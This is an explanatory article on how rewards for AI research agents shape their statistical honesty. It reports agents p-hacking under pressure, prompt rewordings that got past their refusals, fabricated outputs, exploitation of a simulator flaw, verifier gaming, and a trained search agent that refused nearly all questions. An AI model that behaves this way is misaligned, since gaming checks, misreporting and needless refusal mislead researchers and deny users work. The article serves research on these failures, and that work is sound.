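# Reward designs for research agents that credit truth over positive findings

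## Why paying research agents for significant results goes wrong

A research agent is a language model that plans analyses, writes and runs code on data, and reports conclusions with little supervision. The most ambitious ones are called AI scientists. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for agents that generate hypotheses, plan experiments and carry out a whole research workflow with minimal human intervention. In simpler everyday use, a researcher puts a dataset in a folder, types a question, and has an estimate and a draft some minutes later. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents.

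A reward is a score used to judge which of the resulting analyses are good. Training adjusts the agent to raise this score, or a user chooses among the agent's finished outputs by it. Statistical significance is a tempting reward because it is a single number, software can compute it without human help, and journals have long favoured papers that have it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes scientific publishing as a filter that selects positive results over negative ones. Language models learn from the text that passes this filter, so an agent has probably seen far more reports that found an effect than reports that found none before it receives any reward.

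An agent rewarded for significant results can find them by searching long enough, even when there is no real effect. Researchers have therefore proposed rewarding other things, such as agreement with the known answer in simulated data, well-founded reports of no effect, or success on data the agent has never seen.

### Significance, and how to manufacture it

Suppose a lottery admits half the applicants to a job-training programme, and a year later the participants earn $40 a month more than the rest. Earnings vary for many reasons, and two randomly drawn groups would almost never have exactly the same average, so the $40 might be luck. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. A p-value of 0.03 means that a programme with no effect would produce a gap this large or larger in about three trials out of a hundred. Researchers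 call a result significant when its p-value falls below a set threshold, usually 0.05.

People often misread the p-value as the probability that the programme is useless. The p-value also doesn't measure how big the effect is, since with enough participants a gain of 50 cents a month can be significant.

If there is no effect and the analyst chose the test before seeing the data, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A p-value below 0.05 then turns up 5% of the time, so the threshold limits the rate of false alarms. Gunsilius and colleagues write this guarantee as Pr(p ≤ α) ≤ α, where α is the threshold. If the analyst instead chose the analysis after inspecting the data, the relevant quantity is the probability of a small p-value *given that the analyst chose this analysis*, which can exceed α.

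A null result is a report that no effect was found. If a study estimates that a programme raises earnings by $2 a month, with a margin of error of $5 either way, it has shown that any effect is small. If the margin of error is $300, the study was too imprecise to show whether the effect is large or small. A reward for statistical significance gives both reports zero.

An analyst makes many choices between the raw data and a p-value, such as whether to measure earnings after six months or twelve, whether to count people who never turned up, and whether to adjust for age and education. A specification is one complete set of these choices, covering the sample, variables, model and test. Five yes-or-no choices give 32 specifications, and a sensible person could defend most of them. P-hacking means trying several specifications and reporting one that gives a significant result. In a popular version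 described by the methods blog Data Colada, the analyst finds nothing in the full sample, then checks subgroups such as women, the young and Republicans until one shows a significant result. P-hacking is hard to spot from the final report because each p-value can be calculated correctly, and the reader does not know how many other tests the analyst ran.

### Twenty outcomes and no effect

Suppose an agent has data from a randomised trial of a job-training programme that has no effect. The trial has 20 outcome measures, including employment, earnings, debt and health. For simplicity, we assume the measures are statistically independent. The agent earns one point for any report with a p-value below 0.05, and nothing otherwise.

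An agent that picks one outcome beforehand and tests only that earns the point 5% of the time. An agent that tests all 20 and reports the smallest p-value earns it whenever at least one falls below 0.05. Each test has a 0.95 probability of giving a p-value above 0.05, so all 20 do with probability 0.95^20, or 0.36, and the agent earns the point with probability 0.64. For k independent tests at threshold α, the probability of earning the point is 1 − (1 − α)^k. At α = 0.05, that is 26% for six tests and more than 99% for a hundred.

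This matters even if the agent doesn't always pick the smallest p-value. In one of their simulations, Gunsilius and colleagues model a selector that reports the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. With 20 outcomes, such an agent would still earn its point 52% of the time (0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.05).

Real outcomes are rarely independent. People who find work also earn more and owe less, so a chance difference in employment tends to come with chance differences in earnings and debt, and 20 related tests give an agent fewer than 20 separate chances at a significant result. If every pair of the 20 test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one significant result falls from 64% to about 42%. At a correlation of 0.9 it is about 15%, and if all 20 measure exactly the same thing it is 5%, the same as for a single test. Correlation only partly limits the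 problem, because an agent that runs out of outcomes can still vary the subgroups, time windows and control variables.

A 64% chance of a false alarm on each useless programme can make an even larger share of an agent's findings false. If ten of 100 programmes work, an agent whose single fixed test catches eight of them also raises, on average, 4.5 false alarms among the 90 useless programmes, so 36% of the effects it claims are false. (The false discovery rate is the expected share of claimed findings that are false.) An agent that searches 20 independent outcomes per programme can claim at most ten real effects, plus about 58 false ones. At least 85% of its findings are false, and it earns more than five times as many points as the first agent.

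Fitting a hundred models in search of a significant result takes a person days, and they may get bored or ashamed, which used to limit the practice. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents fit 100 specifications each and then choose one to report. A complete analysis, including all 100 specifications, took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

### Training and selection

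A reward can shape the agent's behavior during training. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, a scorer rates each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the agent is trained this way on the 20-outcome trial, early on it will sometimes test one outcome and sometimes browse through all 20. Sessions with browsing earn the point 64% of the time, compared with 5% for sessions that test one outcome, so training strengthens browsing and the habit of writing up only the significant result, even if nobody tells the agent to p-hack or intends it to.

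This is a case of reward hacking, or getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In discussing simulated experiments, Tomašev and colleagues note that autonomous agents are particularly good at finding exploits that earn the implemented reward but miss its objective. Learning to cheat on one task may also lead to misbehavior elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to engage in deception and sabotage in other settings.

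A reward for significance can also act after the agent has finished, when someone runs many sessions and keeps the best. The model does not change, and every session can be honest. Suppose 20 agents each test a different outcome of the useless programme, chosen in advance. Each test is valid and has a 5% false-alarm rate, but a user who keeps whichever report is significant will have one to keep 64% of the time. The person or program that sorts the outputs is now doing the searching instead of the agent. Teaching agents to be scrupulous therefore solves only part of the problem, and a lab that trains an agent on significance and then filters its outputs by significance distorts the results twice.

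### What agents do when someone wants a finding

In the closest real counterpart to the 20-outcome example, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a randomised trial of an employment-support programme with 2,000 participants at four sites. They recorded nine outcomes at both 6 and 12 months, for 18 measures in all, and every true effect was zero. The agent had to regress an outcome on treatment, but could choose the outcome, date, sample and exact model. They asked it for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study.

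The four agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Testing eighteen independent outcomes would produce at least one significant result by chance 60% of the time, and these outcomes are presumably correlated, which would lower that figure. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so the agents at the top of the range must have also used subgroups and model choices.

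Agents' attempts to restrain themselves did not reliably stop them from favouring better-looking results. When the same researchers gave GPT-6-Luna survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state, it explicitly tried to limit its own search. Yet when they reran it on subsamples of the data, it chose its original analysis 2.42 times as often where that analysis gave a result at least as favourable as the first time as where the result was less favourable. Some agents also corrected their p-values for the number of tests, but this did not fix the results because they had decided which tests to count after seeing the data. The pattern did not appear in every case. When asked for the most statistically compelling result on data from a well-known minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept returning to the same specification whatever the subsample showed.

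Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) give a milder picture in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* They tested two models on four published papers, using eight prompts that varied in framing and pressure, and ran each combination ten times, for 640 sessions in total. The agents refused when asked outright to p-hack, but complied when the prompt presented the same search as responsible methodology that reports the upper end of the plausible estimates. Miao and colleagues, summarising this experiment and a related one, report that standard prompts and prompts that merely hinted at a preferred direction shifted the estimates only modestly, while explicit prompts that got past the agents' restraint inflated them.

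A mild request for something compelling produced a lot of false significance in the simulated trial but changed little in the experiment based on published papers. Differences between the models may be part of the reason, but the more likely explanation is how much choice the agents had. A published paper comes with a question and usually a main outcome, so an agent that follows the textbook has few choices to make. The simulated trial offered 18 measures and no instruction about which one mattered. If this explanation is right, the agents' refusals offer little protection in open-ended research, where nobody asks for p-hacking and the agent picks its own question.

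Ordinary researchers also use, in good faith, the rewording that got past the refusals. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent trying to reproduce a published effect of 0.18 (p = 0.03), whose first run gives 0.12 (p = 0.08). If told to try "alternative defensible approaches" and keep the specification closest to the original, the agent can change the control variables or drop part of the sample until it gets the published number, then call this a robustness check. In the paper's tests of such confirming prompts, Claude Code and Codex went further than specification search in at least one respect, fabricating outputs for an analysis that they had correctly judged impossible to complete.

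Pressure can also change an agent's conclusion without changing its estimates. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's methodological choices from its verdict, the step at which it turns estimates into a claim. In repeated runs of Claude Code and Codex on a question about immigration, an instruction to confirm the hypothesis barely changed the estimates. However, it flipped Claude Code's verdicts, while having little effect on Codex's. A reward would miss this if it checked only the estimate or only the conclusion, without comparing the two.

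Miao and colleagues gave each agent a short statement of belief, for example for or against immigration, and told it to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result. Each agent then worked through ten rounds of ten specifications. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical estimates. The gap widened round by round as they pursued different leads, and widened again when each agent chose which of its 100 specifications to report. A reward for significance would probably affect the same two steps, the choice of leads and the choice of what to report. Gunsilius and colleagues think the latest models have become robust to steering by such personas, so the effect may now be smaller.

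### Real users

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes a case outside the laboratory, an agent that helps Meta's staff with A/B tests. These experiments show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. The staff who use the agent generally hope the new version wins. In "a number of sessions" the agent recommended ways to p-hack, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. The paper gives no rate, so the practice may be rare.

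Users also pushed the agent toward significant results. One asked whether there was "any 7-day period" in which the treatment group's result was significant. A four-week experiment contains 22 such periods. They overlap, so they are correlated, but searching them repeats the problem of the 20-outcome search. Another user noticed that removing a certain date would make the result significant, and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it. Daley and colleagues see this as the kind of reframing that got past the refusals in the experiment by Asher and colleagues. Such prompts occasionally succeeded.

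Meta's engineers had already built the agent so that the model only chooses which procedures to run, and deterministic code computes every number in its reports. This guards against invented figures and arithmetic slips but not against p-hacking, because if someone picks the best week of four, the code still computes that week's p-value correctly. The team responded by auditing finished sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added after the fact, and experiments that users extended after seeing the results. It also asks that product launch decisions rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration that the experimenters fixed beforehand, though the agent may look anywhere when it is debugging.

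All of this evidence comes from prompting a finished model, and none of these studies trained an agent on a significance reward. Such training would probably have a stronger effect. A prompt has to overcome the model's existing reluctance every time, whereas a reward applied over thousands of sessions can gradually reduce that reluctance. The reward reinforces any wording or method that produces significant results, including ones no experimenter has thought of. Developers also train models to be honest, which may offset some of the pressure. The arithmetic of the 20 outcomes shows the direction of the incentive, but these studies don't measure how far a trained agent would follow it.

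### What to ask of a replacement

Any reward that is to take the place of significance has to answer three questions.

- Where does the scorer's knowledge of the truth come from?
- Does an agent that reports honestly earn the most it can expect to earn?
- What is the cheapest way to score well without finding the truth?

A design can do well on one of these and badly on another. How it has been used also matters. Researchers have trained agents on some designs, used others only to evaluate agents, and proposed others without trying them.

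The significance reward fails all three. Its scorer can't check whether a finding is true. It only compares the data with what chance would produce in a test fixed beforehand. An honest agent studying the useless job-training programme earns its point 5% of the time, when it could have earned it 64% of the time by trying more specifications. The cheapest exploit is to run one more specification, which costs less than two cents.

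## Rewards checked against simulated data with a known answer

Whoever writes the program that generates a dataset decides what is true of it. If the program simulates a job-training scheme and draws the earnings of participants and non-participants from the same distribution, the scheme has no effect, and a scorer can mark "no effect" as right without asking an expert or waiting for a replication. The scorer can then give a correct null result as many points as a correct positive finding, and deduct points from an agent that searches 20 outcomes and reports the one that looks best by chance. Simulated datasets are also easy to produce, so developers can make the thousands of marked examples that reinforcement learning needs.

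An answer key is the stored correct result that a scorer compares with the agent's report. Several groups have used answer keys from simulated data to evaluate finished agents, and *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) used them to train an agent.

### Training Fisher-R1

The researchers built 8,642 synthetic tasks by combining 27 statistical methods with invented study settings, several sample sizes, three effect sizes (none, borderline and medium), two question styles and three random seeds. They tuned the borderline effect size by simulation so that the results fall where significance is ambiguous. For each method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a script that generates suitable data, and the researchers checked the script. The script also runs the standard test on the data it generates, then stores the p-value and whether the test rejects the hypothesis of no effect as the answer key.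 The agent gets the data, a description of the study and a question, and must choose the test itself.

The researchers trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify). They first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through 4,611 of the tasks by a fixed routine of exploring the data, checking assumptions, choosing a method and drawing a conclusion. They kept the 3,851 transcripts that passed their quality checks, which included agreement with the answer key, and trained Qwen to reproduce them. Then, in reinforcement learning, Qwen attempted each task eight times, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

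Each attempt's reward is

R = V × (0.9 × r_p + 0.1 × r_c)

The validity gate V equals 1 if the session contains reasoning, executable code and a final answer in the required format, and 0 otherwise. The conclusion score r_c is 1 if the agent's decision matches the key at the 0.05 threshold, and 0 if not. It has little weight because the decision mostly follows from the p-value. The remaining term, r_p, measures how close the agent's p-value is to the one in the key.

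Plain subtraction would measure closeness badly. The p-values 0.5 and 0.6 both mean that there is next to no evidence of an effect, while 0.1 and 0.0000000001 lie about equally far apart but stand for weak and overwhelming evidence. The researchers therefore convert each p-value with the formula z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal curve's cumulative probability. The result is the number of standard errors from zero at which a normally distributed estimate would have that p-value, so 0.05 becomes 1.96. They cap z at 5, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0000006, so differences beyond that point don't count. Then

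r_p = exp(−|z(agent) − z(key)|)

A perfect match scores 1, a gap of one unit 0.37, and a gap of two units 0.14.

One synthetic task asks whether response times differ between two groups of servers, based on 200 web requests. A few very slow requests heavily skew the times, and the answer key comes from a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks. Its p-value is 0.0184, or 2.36 on the z scale, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. Suppose an agent runs Welch's t-test, which compares averages, and gets a p-value of 0.0712, or 1.80 on the z scale. The gap in z is about 0.55, so r_p is 0.575. The agent fails to reject, so r_c is 0, and its reward is 0.9 × 0.575 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.52. An agent that ran the Mann–Whitney test would earn 1.

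Suppose a dataset has no effect and a key of 0.62. An agent that reports 0.62 and does not reject earns the full point, while one that searches until it can report 0.03 earns 0.17. An agent also has little to gain by nudging a result across the threshold, because reporting 0.051 when the key is 0.049 still earns about 0.88.

### Results on real data

To test whether the skill carried over, Miao, Mu and colleagues built P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks with real data from economics papers, biology papers and biostatistics course notes. One task asks whether telephone therapy reduced depression among older people living alone in Tamil Nadu. Its answer key is a p-value of 0.876 and a decision not to reject the null hypothesis. The researchers took each key from a logged run of the reference analysis, and experts audited every task. There are 203 easy tasks and 222 hard ones, which need careful model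 specification or contain data problems that the researchers added, such as outliers.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. A p-value counts as close if it is within 0.5 of the key on the z scale.

| Model | Easy: right conclusion | Easy: p-value also close | Hard: right conclusion | Hard: p-value also close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 13.2 |
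| Fisher-R1-7B | 87.0 | 65.7 | 63.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |

Training raised every score, in the smaller model by more than 25 points on three of the four measures, but Fisher-R1 still gets about two-thirds of the hard p-values wrong. Fisher-R1-14B and GPT-5.4 are closer than the paper suggests when it claims that Fisher-R1-14B outperforms GPT-5.4. Fisher-R1-14B reaches the right conclusion more often on hard tasks and less often on easy ones. On the stricter measure, the two are level on easy tasks and 2.5 points apart on hard ones, where each model's score has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points between runs. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the result shows that a small trained model could match a leading model of that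 spring but doesn't show that it would match a current one.

The researchers also trained the 7B model with each stage left out. On hard tasks, by the stricter measure, imitation alone raised its score only from 13.2% to 14.3%, while reinforcement learning alone raised it to 25.2% and the two together to 30.6%. On easy tasks, imitation alone lowered the score, but imitation followed by reinforcement learning scored far higher than either stage alone. Imitation seems to have given the model a wider range of things to try, from which the reward could select. All these versions used the same reward formula, so the experiment can't show how much the p-value term contributes, or how an agent rewarded for significance would have done on the same tasks.

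An error analysis of one run per task helps explain the gain. By the stricter measure, the untrained 7B model solved 124 of the 425 tasks and the trained model solved 212. Sessions that broke down for operational reasons fell from 185 to 36, so the agent became better at finishing its work. It also became better at statistics. Errors in choosing the method fell only from 50 to 29, but these counts understate the improvement, because a session that breaks down never gets as far as choosing a method. Among the sessions that did not break down, the share with such errors fell from about 21% to 7%. Of the trained model's 213 failures, 78 came from a badly specified model or design and 65 from mishandling flawed data.

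### What the key counts as correct

The answer key in these tasks is the result of one standard test on one simulated dataset, which can differ from the truth set by the generator. If a third of the 8,642 training tasks have no effect, the usual 5% false alarm rate means that about 144 of them would have a key that marks a false finding as correct, and an agent that rightly suspected a fluke would lose points for saying so. The opposite error is more common among the borderline tasks, where the effect is real but the standard test often misses it. Because the key allows only two decisions, it also can't distinguish a precise null result from an imprecise one.

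Miao, Mu and colleagues chose this so that the key would match what a correct analysis of that dataset would produce. No analyst can tell from the data alone that a dataset belongs to the unlucky 5%. Scoring against the truth can also reward guessing. If two-thirds of the simulated datasets contain an effect, an agent that always answers "effect" without looking at the data is right two-thirds of the time, and training would teach it to claim effects on weak evidence. A fixed threshold removes the advantage of doing so.

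Scoring against the truth catches errors that a standard method would also make. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) had agents measure the thermal properties of a simulated material using a supplied heat-conduction simulator. In some tasks, the simulator lacked part of the physics. In one case it left out a glued joint in the sample, and its best fit looked nearly perfect but gave a conductivity 12% too low. If the answer key had been copied from that fit, the wrong value would have been scored as correct.

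Weston and colleagues scored the agents' 95% ranges against the true values with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score for stating one's real uncertainty. Where the simulator lacked physics, the ranges from Claude Opus 5.5 at its default setting contained the true value 62% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-6 Astra.

When the true answer is known, a scorer can also measure false alarms directly. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated monthly returns and eight candidate predictors, and asked whether forecasts based on these data would beat the historical average. In 110 samples where nothing predicted returns, the agents said yes 16% to 44% of the time. A conventional test corrected for the number of predictors found predictability in 8% of the samples.

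Neither of these studies trained an agent on its scores. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a set of synthetic biobanks that includes one world with no effect, suggests that newly generated worlds could serve as a training reward.

A second difficulty is that several methods may be defensible, but the answer key contains the result of only one. In the server example, the Mann–Whitney test suits the question of whether one group tends to be slower. Welch's test compares averages, which matter to someone who pays for total computing time. One plain version of the training question is only whether latency differs between two servers, so either test could fit. An agent that chose Welch's test for a good reason would still receive 0.52, the same as one that chose it carelessly.

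The reward does not score the method directly, because several methods may be acceptable. But the p-value term still indirectly favours the method used in the answer key, since a defensible alternative loses points whenever its p-value differs from the key's. The term also misses some poor choices of method, because when the evidence is overwhelming, a sound test and a poor one may both give p-values beyond the cap and earn full marks.

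The reward also does not address the search over 20 outcomes. Every task names one hypothesis, and Miao, Mu and colleagues state that their evaluation does not cover correction for multiple comparisons. Liu found that the best of the eight predictors was significant before such a correction in 41 of 80 samples in which nothing predicted returns. Fisher-R1 is trained to test a stated hypothesis, but its training does not reward disclosing how a hypothesis was chosen.

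Finally, the generator may be wrong. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, built simulated worlds with hidden laws for an agent to discover. In one family of tasks, the agent repeatedly found a conserved quantity that fitted the data down to the numerical noise but was not the intended one. An audit showed that the generator had produced it by accident. A training reward based on the answer key would have penalised a true discovery.

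### Scoring well without a sound analysis

Fisher-R1's generator uses the same script for every task with a given method, so an agent could learn to recognise the script instead of the statistical problem. For example, it could learn to choose the Mann–Whitney test whenever it sees two groups with skewed values, and a mixed-effects model whenever a task mentions users nested within segments. Such associations are part of what a statistics course teaches, so it is hard to separate skill from gaming. The improvement on P-Bench, which uses real data, is evidence that the agent learned something beyond the scripts. Miao, Mu and colleagues also compared the wording of the training and test questions and found no near-duplicates. This rules out memorised questions, but the two sets could still share conventions about which test goes with which kind of data.

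Liu found a clear case of agents exploiting a flaw in a simulation. In an earlier version, the random shocks came from a limited pool of historical values, so sequences of returns repeated. Some submitted models matched the current sequence to an earlier copy and read off the value that followed it. Liu identified 41 such runs by one agent, GPT-6.1 Terra. Scoring the forecasts on later, unseen months did not reveal this, because the same sequences recurred in those months. Liu took the main error rates from a new simulation with fresh random shocks. No one had trained these agents on the simulator's scores, and a trained agent would have had thousands of attempts to find the flaw.

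Research on other automatically checked tasks suggests that models learn to exploit such flaws during training. Both *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examine tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often skip the rule and list each example's label, which satisfies the checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports that one language model's reward rose while its correctness fell.

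An easier exploit is to state a p-value that the code never produced. Fisher-R1's gate requires executable code and an answer, but the formula does not compare the reported number with the code's output. Suppose a quick look at the group averages suggests no effect, and the agent writes "p = 0.5, fail to reject". When there is no effect, the correct p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so this guess gets an average closeness score of 0.66, and its decision is right 95% of the time. The expected reward is 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.69. A proper analysis earns more, so training should favour it in the end. But training compares attempts within a group of eight, and early on, when many attempts fail and earn nothing, a guess that earns 0.69 would compare well with the rest of its group.

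In the error analysis, the trained agent never reported a wrong p-value when it had used the right sample, model and settings, so it seems to report mostly what it computed. A scorer could also check that the reported number appears in the log, the full record of the session, but *Beyond fabrication* (2026) shows that such a check would miss misattributed numbers. In papers written by agents, these numbers do exist in the outputs but belong to other results. An agent that had run five tests could therefore report any of the five p-values and pass the check. The paper proposes a checker that traces where each number came from.

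### Answering without the data

An agent may also give the right answer from prior knowledge. Fisher-R1's training tasks make this unlikely because they combine the same invented studies with absent, borderline and medium effects, so a study's subject is little help in guessing its result. The risk is greater with real data, because a model may have been trained on the paper the question comes from.

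Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, changed the data behind 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark about gene activity in single cells. They made three versions of the data for each question: one with the evidence intact but the rows and labels shuffled, one with the evidence removed, and one with the evidence flipped to support another option. They checked every edit by recomputing a statistic chosen in advance, then ran the same agents on every version.

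One benchmark question asks which of four genes identifies the cells that line blood vessels in a human tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that it was missing but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full credit.

Across the 18 questions, agents running on three Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it. Shuffling the data changed their answers no more often than rerunning them did. With the evidence removed, they still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. Only 35% of these runs stated that the data could not settle the question, and most of those still gave the original answer. When the evidence was flipped, 61% of runs switched to the newly supported option, while 30% kept the old answer, which still earned credit.

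Zhang and Li count an answer as grounded in evidence if it is correct on the original data, changes or comes with a warning when the evidence disappears, and follows the evidence when it flips. The Claude agents' accuracy drops from 95% to 41% by that standard. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores highest on this measure, although it was the least accurate model on the original data.

Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned that the data conflicted with it. A scientist may be right to stick to well-established biology when a dataset contradicts it, but would say that the data looked wrong. Agents also followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%). The multiple-choice format explains part of the result after evidence was withdrawn, because an agent can use the remaining data to rule out the other three options.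 When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, credit on withdrawn evidence fell from 77% to 31%, with no loss of accuracy on the intact data.

The strongest evidence that prior knowledge was responsible comes from replacing every gene name in ten questions with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about the level of guessing, while accuracy with data hardly changed. The agents now followed flipped evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, so they had already been able to read the data when the real names were shown. A developer who trains on real datasets could disguise the names in the same way, or generate pairs of datasets with opposite answers and reward the agent only when it gets both right.

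If the flipped version is scored against the original answer key, an agent that follows the new evidence gets zero. Even scoring against a corrected key can fail to show that the agent followed the evidence, as happened with four synthetic genetics problems that Zhang and Li also tested. When they swapped the two groups being compared in one of these problems, the true difference went from 2.40 to −2.40, and Claude Opus 5.5's estimate went from 1.87 to −1.87. Both estimates fell outside the permitted margin, so the agent scored zero both times, just as it would have if it had ignored the swap.

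Even when names are disguised, the shape of the data can suggest a familiar answer. Chauhan gave an agent simulated motion data with neutral variable names and slightly altered physical laws. In one world, air resistance grew with speed to the power 1.6 instead of in proportion to speed. The agent estimated the exponent at about 1.54 but reported the textbook proportional law because that law was simpler. All five laws reported for this world predicted unseen motion well enough to pass, but only one matched the law that had generated the data. Only 22 of the 60 planned trials were graded, and there were almost no comparison runs under the ordinary laws, so the study can't establish how often agents choose a familiar law over their own evidence.

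## Rewarding null results without rewarding inaction

Miao and colleagues trained Fisher-R1 using answer keys that give full credit for a correct null result, but these keys exist only because a program generated the data. With real data, a scorer given only "no significant effect" can't determine whether any effect is negligible or the study was too imprecise to detect it.

*When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of one company's AI pipeline, warns that the absence of a significant result is not evidence of a zero effect. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) reports a more informative null result. It tests whether language models that see their earlier attempts at a task do better if they also see the rewards those attempts earned. On one benchmark of 40 tasks, the average difference was −0.76, with a p-value of 0.86 and a 95% interval from −9.40 to 7.86. The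 p-value alone would not rule out a large effect. The interval limits how large any benefit could be, and the paper notes that even this limit is a small fraction of the method's gain over random sampling.

### A fixed payment for any null

The simplest remedy for the bias toward positive findings is to give a fixed reward of b for any null report, 1 for a positive finding that later checks confirm, and 0 for one that they don't. If the agent thinks a positive claim has probability q of being confirmed, its expected reward is q for making the claim and b for reporting a null, so it reports a null whenever q is below b. It can do this without opening the dataset, by guessing q from the wording of the question.

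Suppose b is 0.1 and ten of 100 job-training programmes work. An agent that reports 100 nulls without looking earns 10 points. An honest agent that runs one fixed test per programme earns 8 points for the effects it catches, nothing for its 4.5 false alarms, and 8.75 points for the 87.5 nulls it reports, for a total of 16.75. Running the tests therefore scores higher than doing nothing, but only for an agent that can already run them. If 44% of its sessions break down and earn nothing, as happened to the smaller model on P-Bench before Fisher-R1's training, its total falls to about 9.4, which is less than the idle agent earns. A larger b weakens the incentive even for a competent agent. At b = 0.5, the honest agent earns 51.75 points and the idle one 50.

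Agents already rely on guesses of this kind. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave four agents medical data in which the right adjustment shows no harm and a tempting wrong one can show harm. The researchers framed the same task in three ways, including as a question about alcohol and one about a vaccine. Claude, Gemini and GLM concluded there was harm more often in the alcohol version, by 24, 44 and 56 percentage points respectively. A flat payment would reward a null result for the vaccine whether it came from the right adjustment or from the agent's prior belief.

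Giving no reward for a null result also has a drawback. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) points out that on a four-option test, a random guess earns 0.25 on average while declining to answer earns 0, so the score favours models that always guess. Data-analysis agents also need some incentive against false positives. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) tested them on data with no effect and found that most of their false "yes" answers came from misreading significance or from running several models and following the most significant one.

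*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adjusts the fixed reward for abstaining to control how often a model abstains. *TIAR* (2026) derives the abstention threshold for a common setting in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is 2p − 1, so a model should abstain when p is below 0.5. This assumes that the model estimates p accurately and has finished learning, and a model still in training can behave very differently.

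### The search agent that stopped answering

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model could search repeatedly, then answer or reply "not enough information". A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0, and abstaining a fixed amount.

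When refusing earned no reward, the agent refused 1.7% of questions and got 49.3% right. When refusing earned a reward of 0.05 or 0.1, it refused 99.9% and got none right.

An agent would probably give up a reward of 1 on half the questions for a certain 0.05 because of how the training procedure compares attempts. It samples 16 attempts at each question and rescales their rewards by the group's average and spread. In a group with 15 wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal's 0.05 becomes the same rescaled reward that a correct answer worth 1 would get in its place. An agent that has not yet learned to search produces many such groups. Once it refuses every question, all 16 attempts earn the same reward, so training has no differences to learn from.

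*KARL* (2026) reports a similar irreversible collapse in factual question answering, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and traces it to groups containing only wrong answers and refusals. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such failures mathematically.

The collapse did not occur when the model first learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a larger model. After that training, a fixed reward led the agent to refuse more questions and to be right more often when it did answer, but it answered fewer questions correctly overall.

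Zhang and colleagues then replaced the fixed payment with one that depends on the question:

refusal reward = 1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ − P

Here p is how often an earlier version of the agent, trained without any reward for refusing, answered this question correctly. The exponent γ, which the researchers call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values lower the reward for refusing. With γ = 0.2, and before the correction P, that reward is 0.04 on a question the earlier agent got right 80% of the time, 0.21 at 30%, and 0.45 at 5% or below. Refusing is then the better choice only when the chance of a right answer is below about a quarter.

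The correction P compares the number of refusals in the current batch with the number the estimates predict. The reward for refusing falls when the agent refuses too often, reaching −1 if it refuses everything, and rises to 1 if it never refuses. This removes the incentive to refuse as the agent drifts toward total refusal.

| Training | Correct, all questions | Refused | Correct, when it answered |
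|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no payment | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| From scratch, fixed 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| From scratch, adaptive (γ = 0.2) | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
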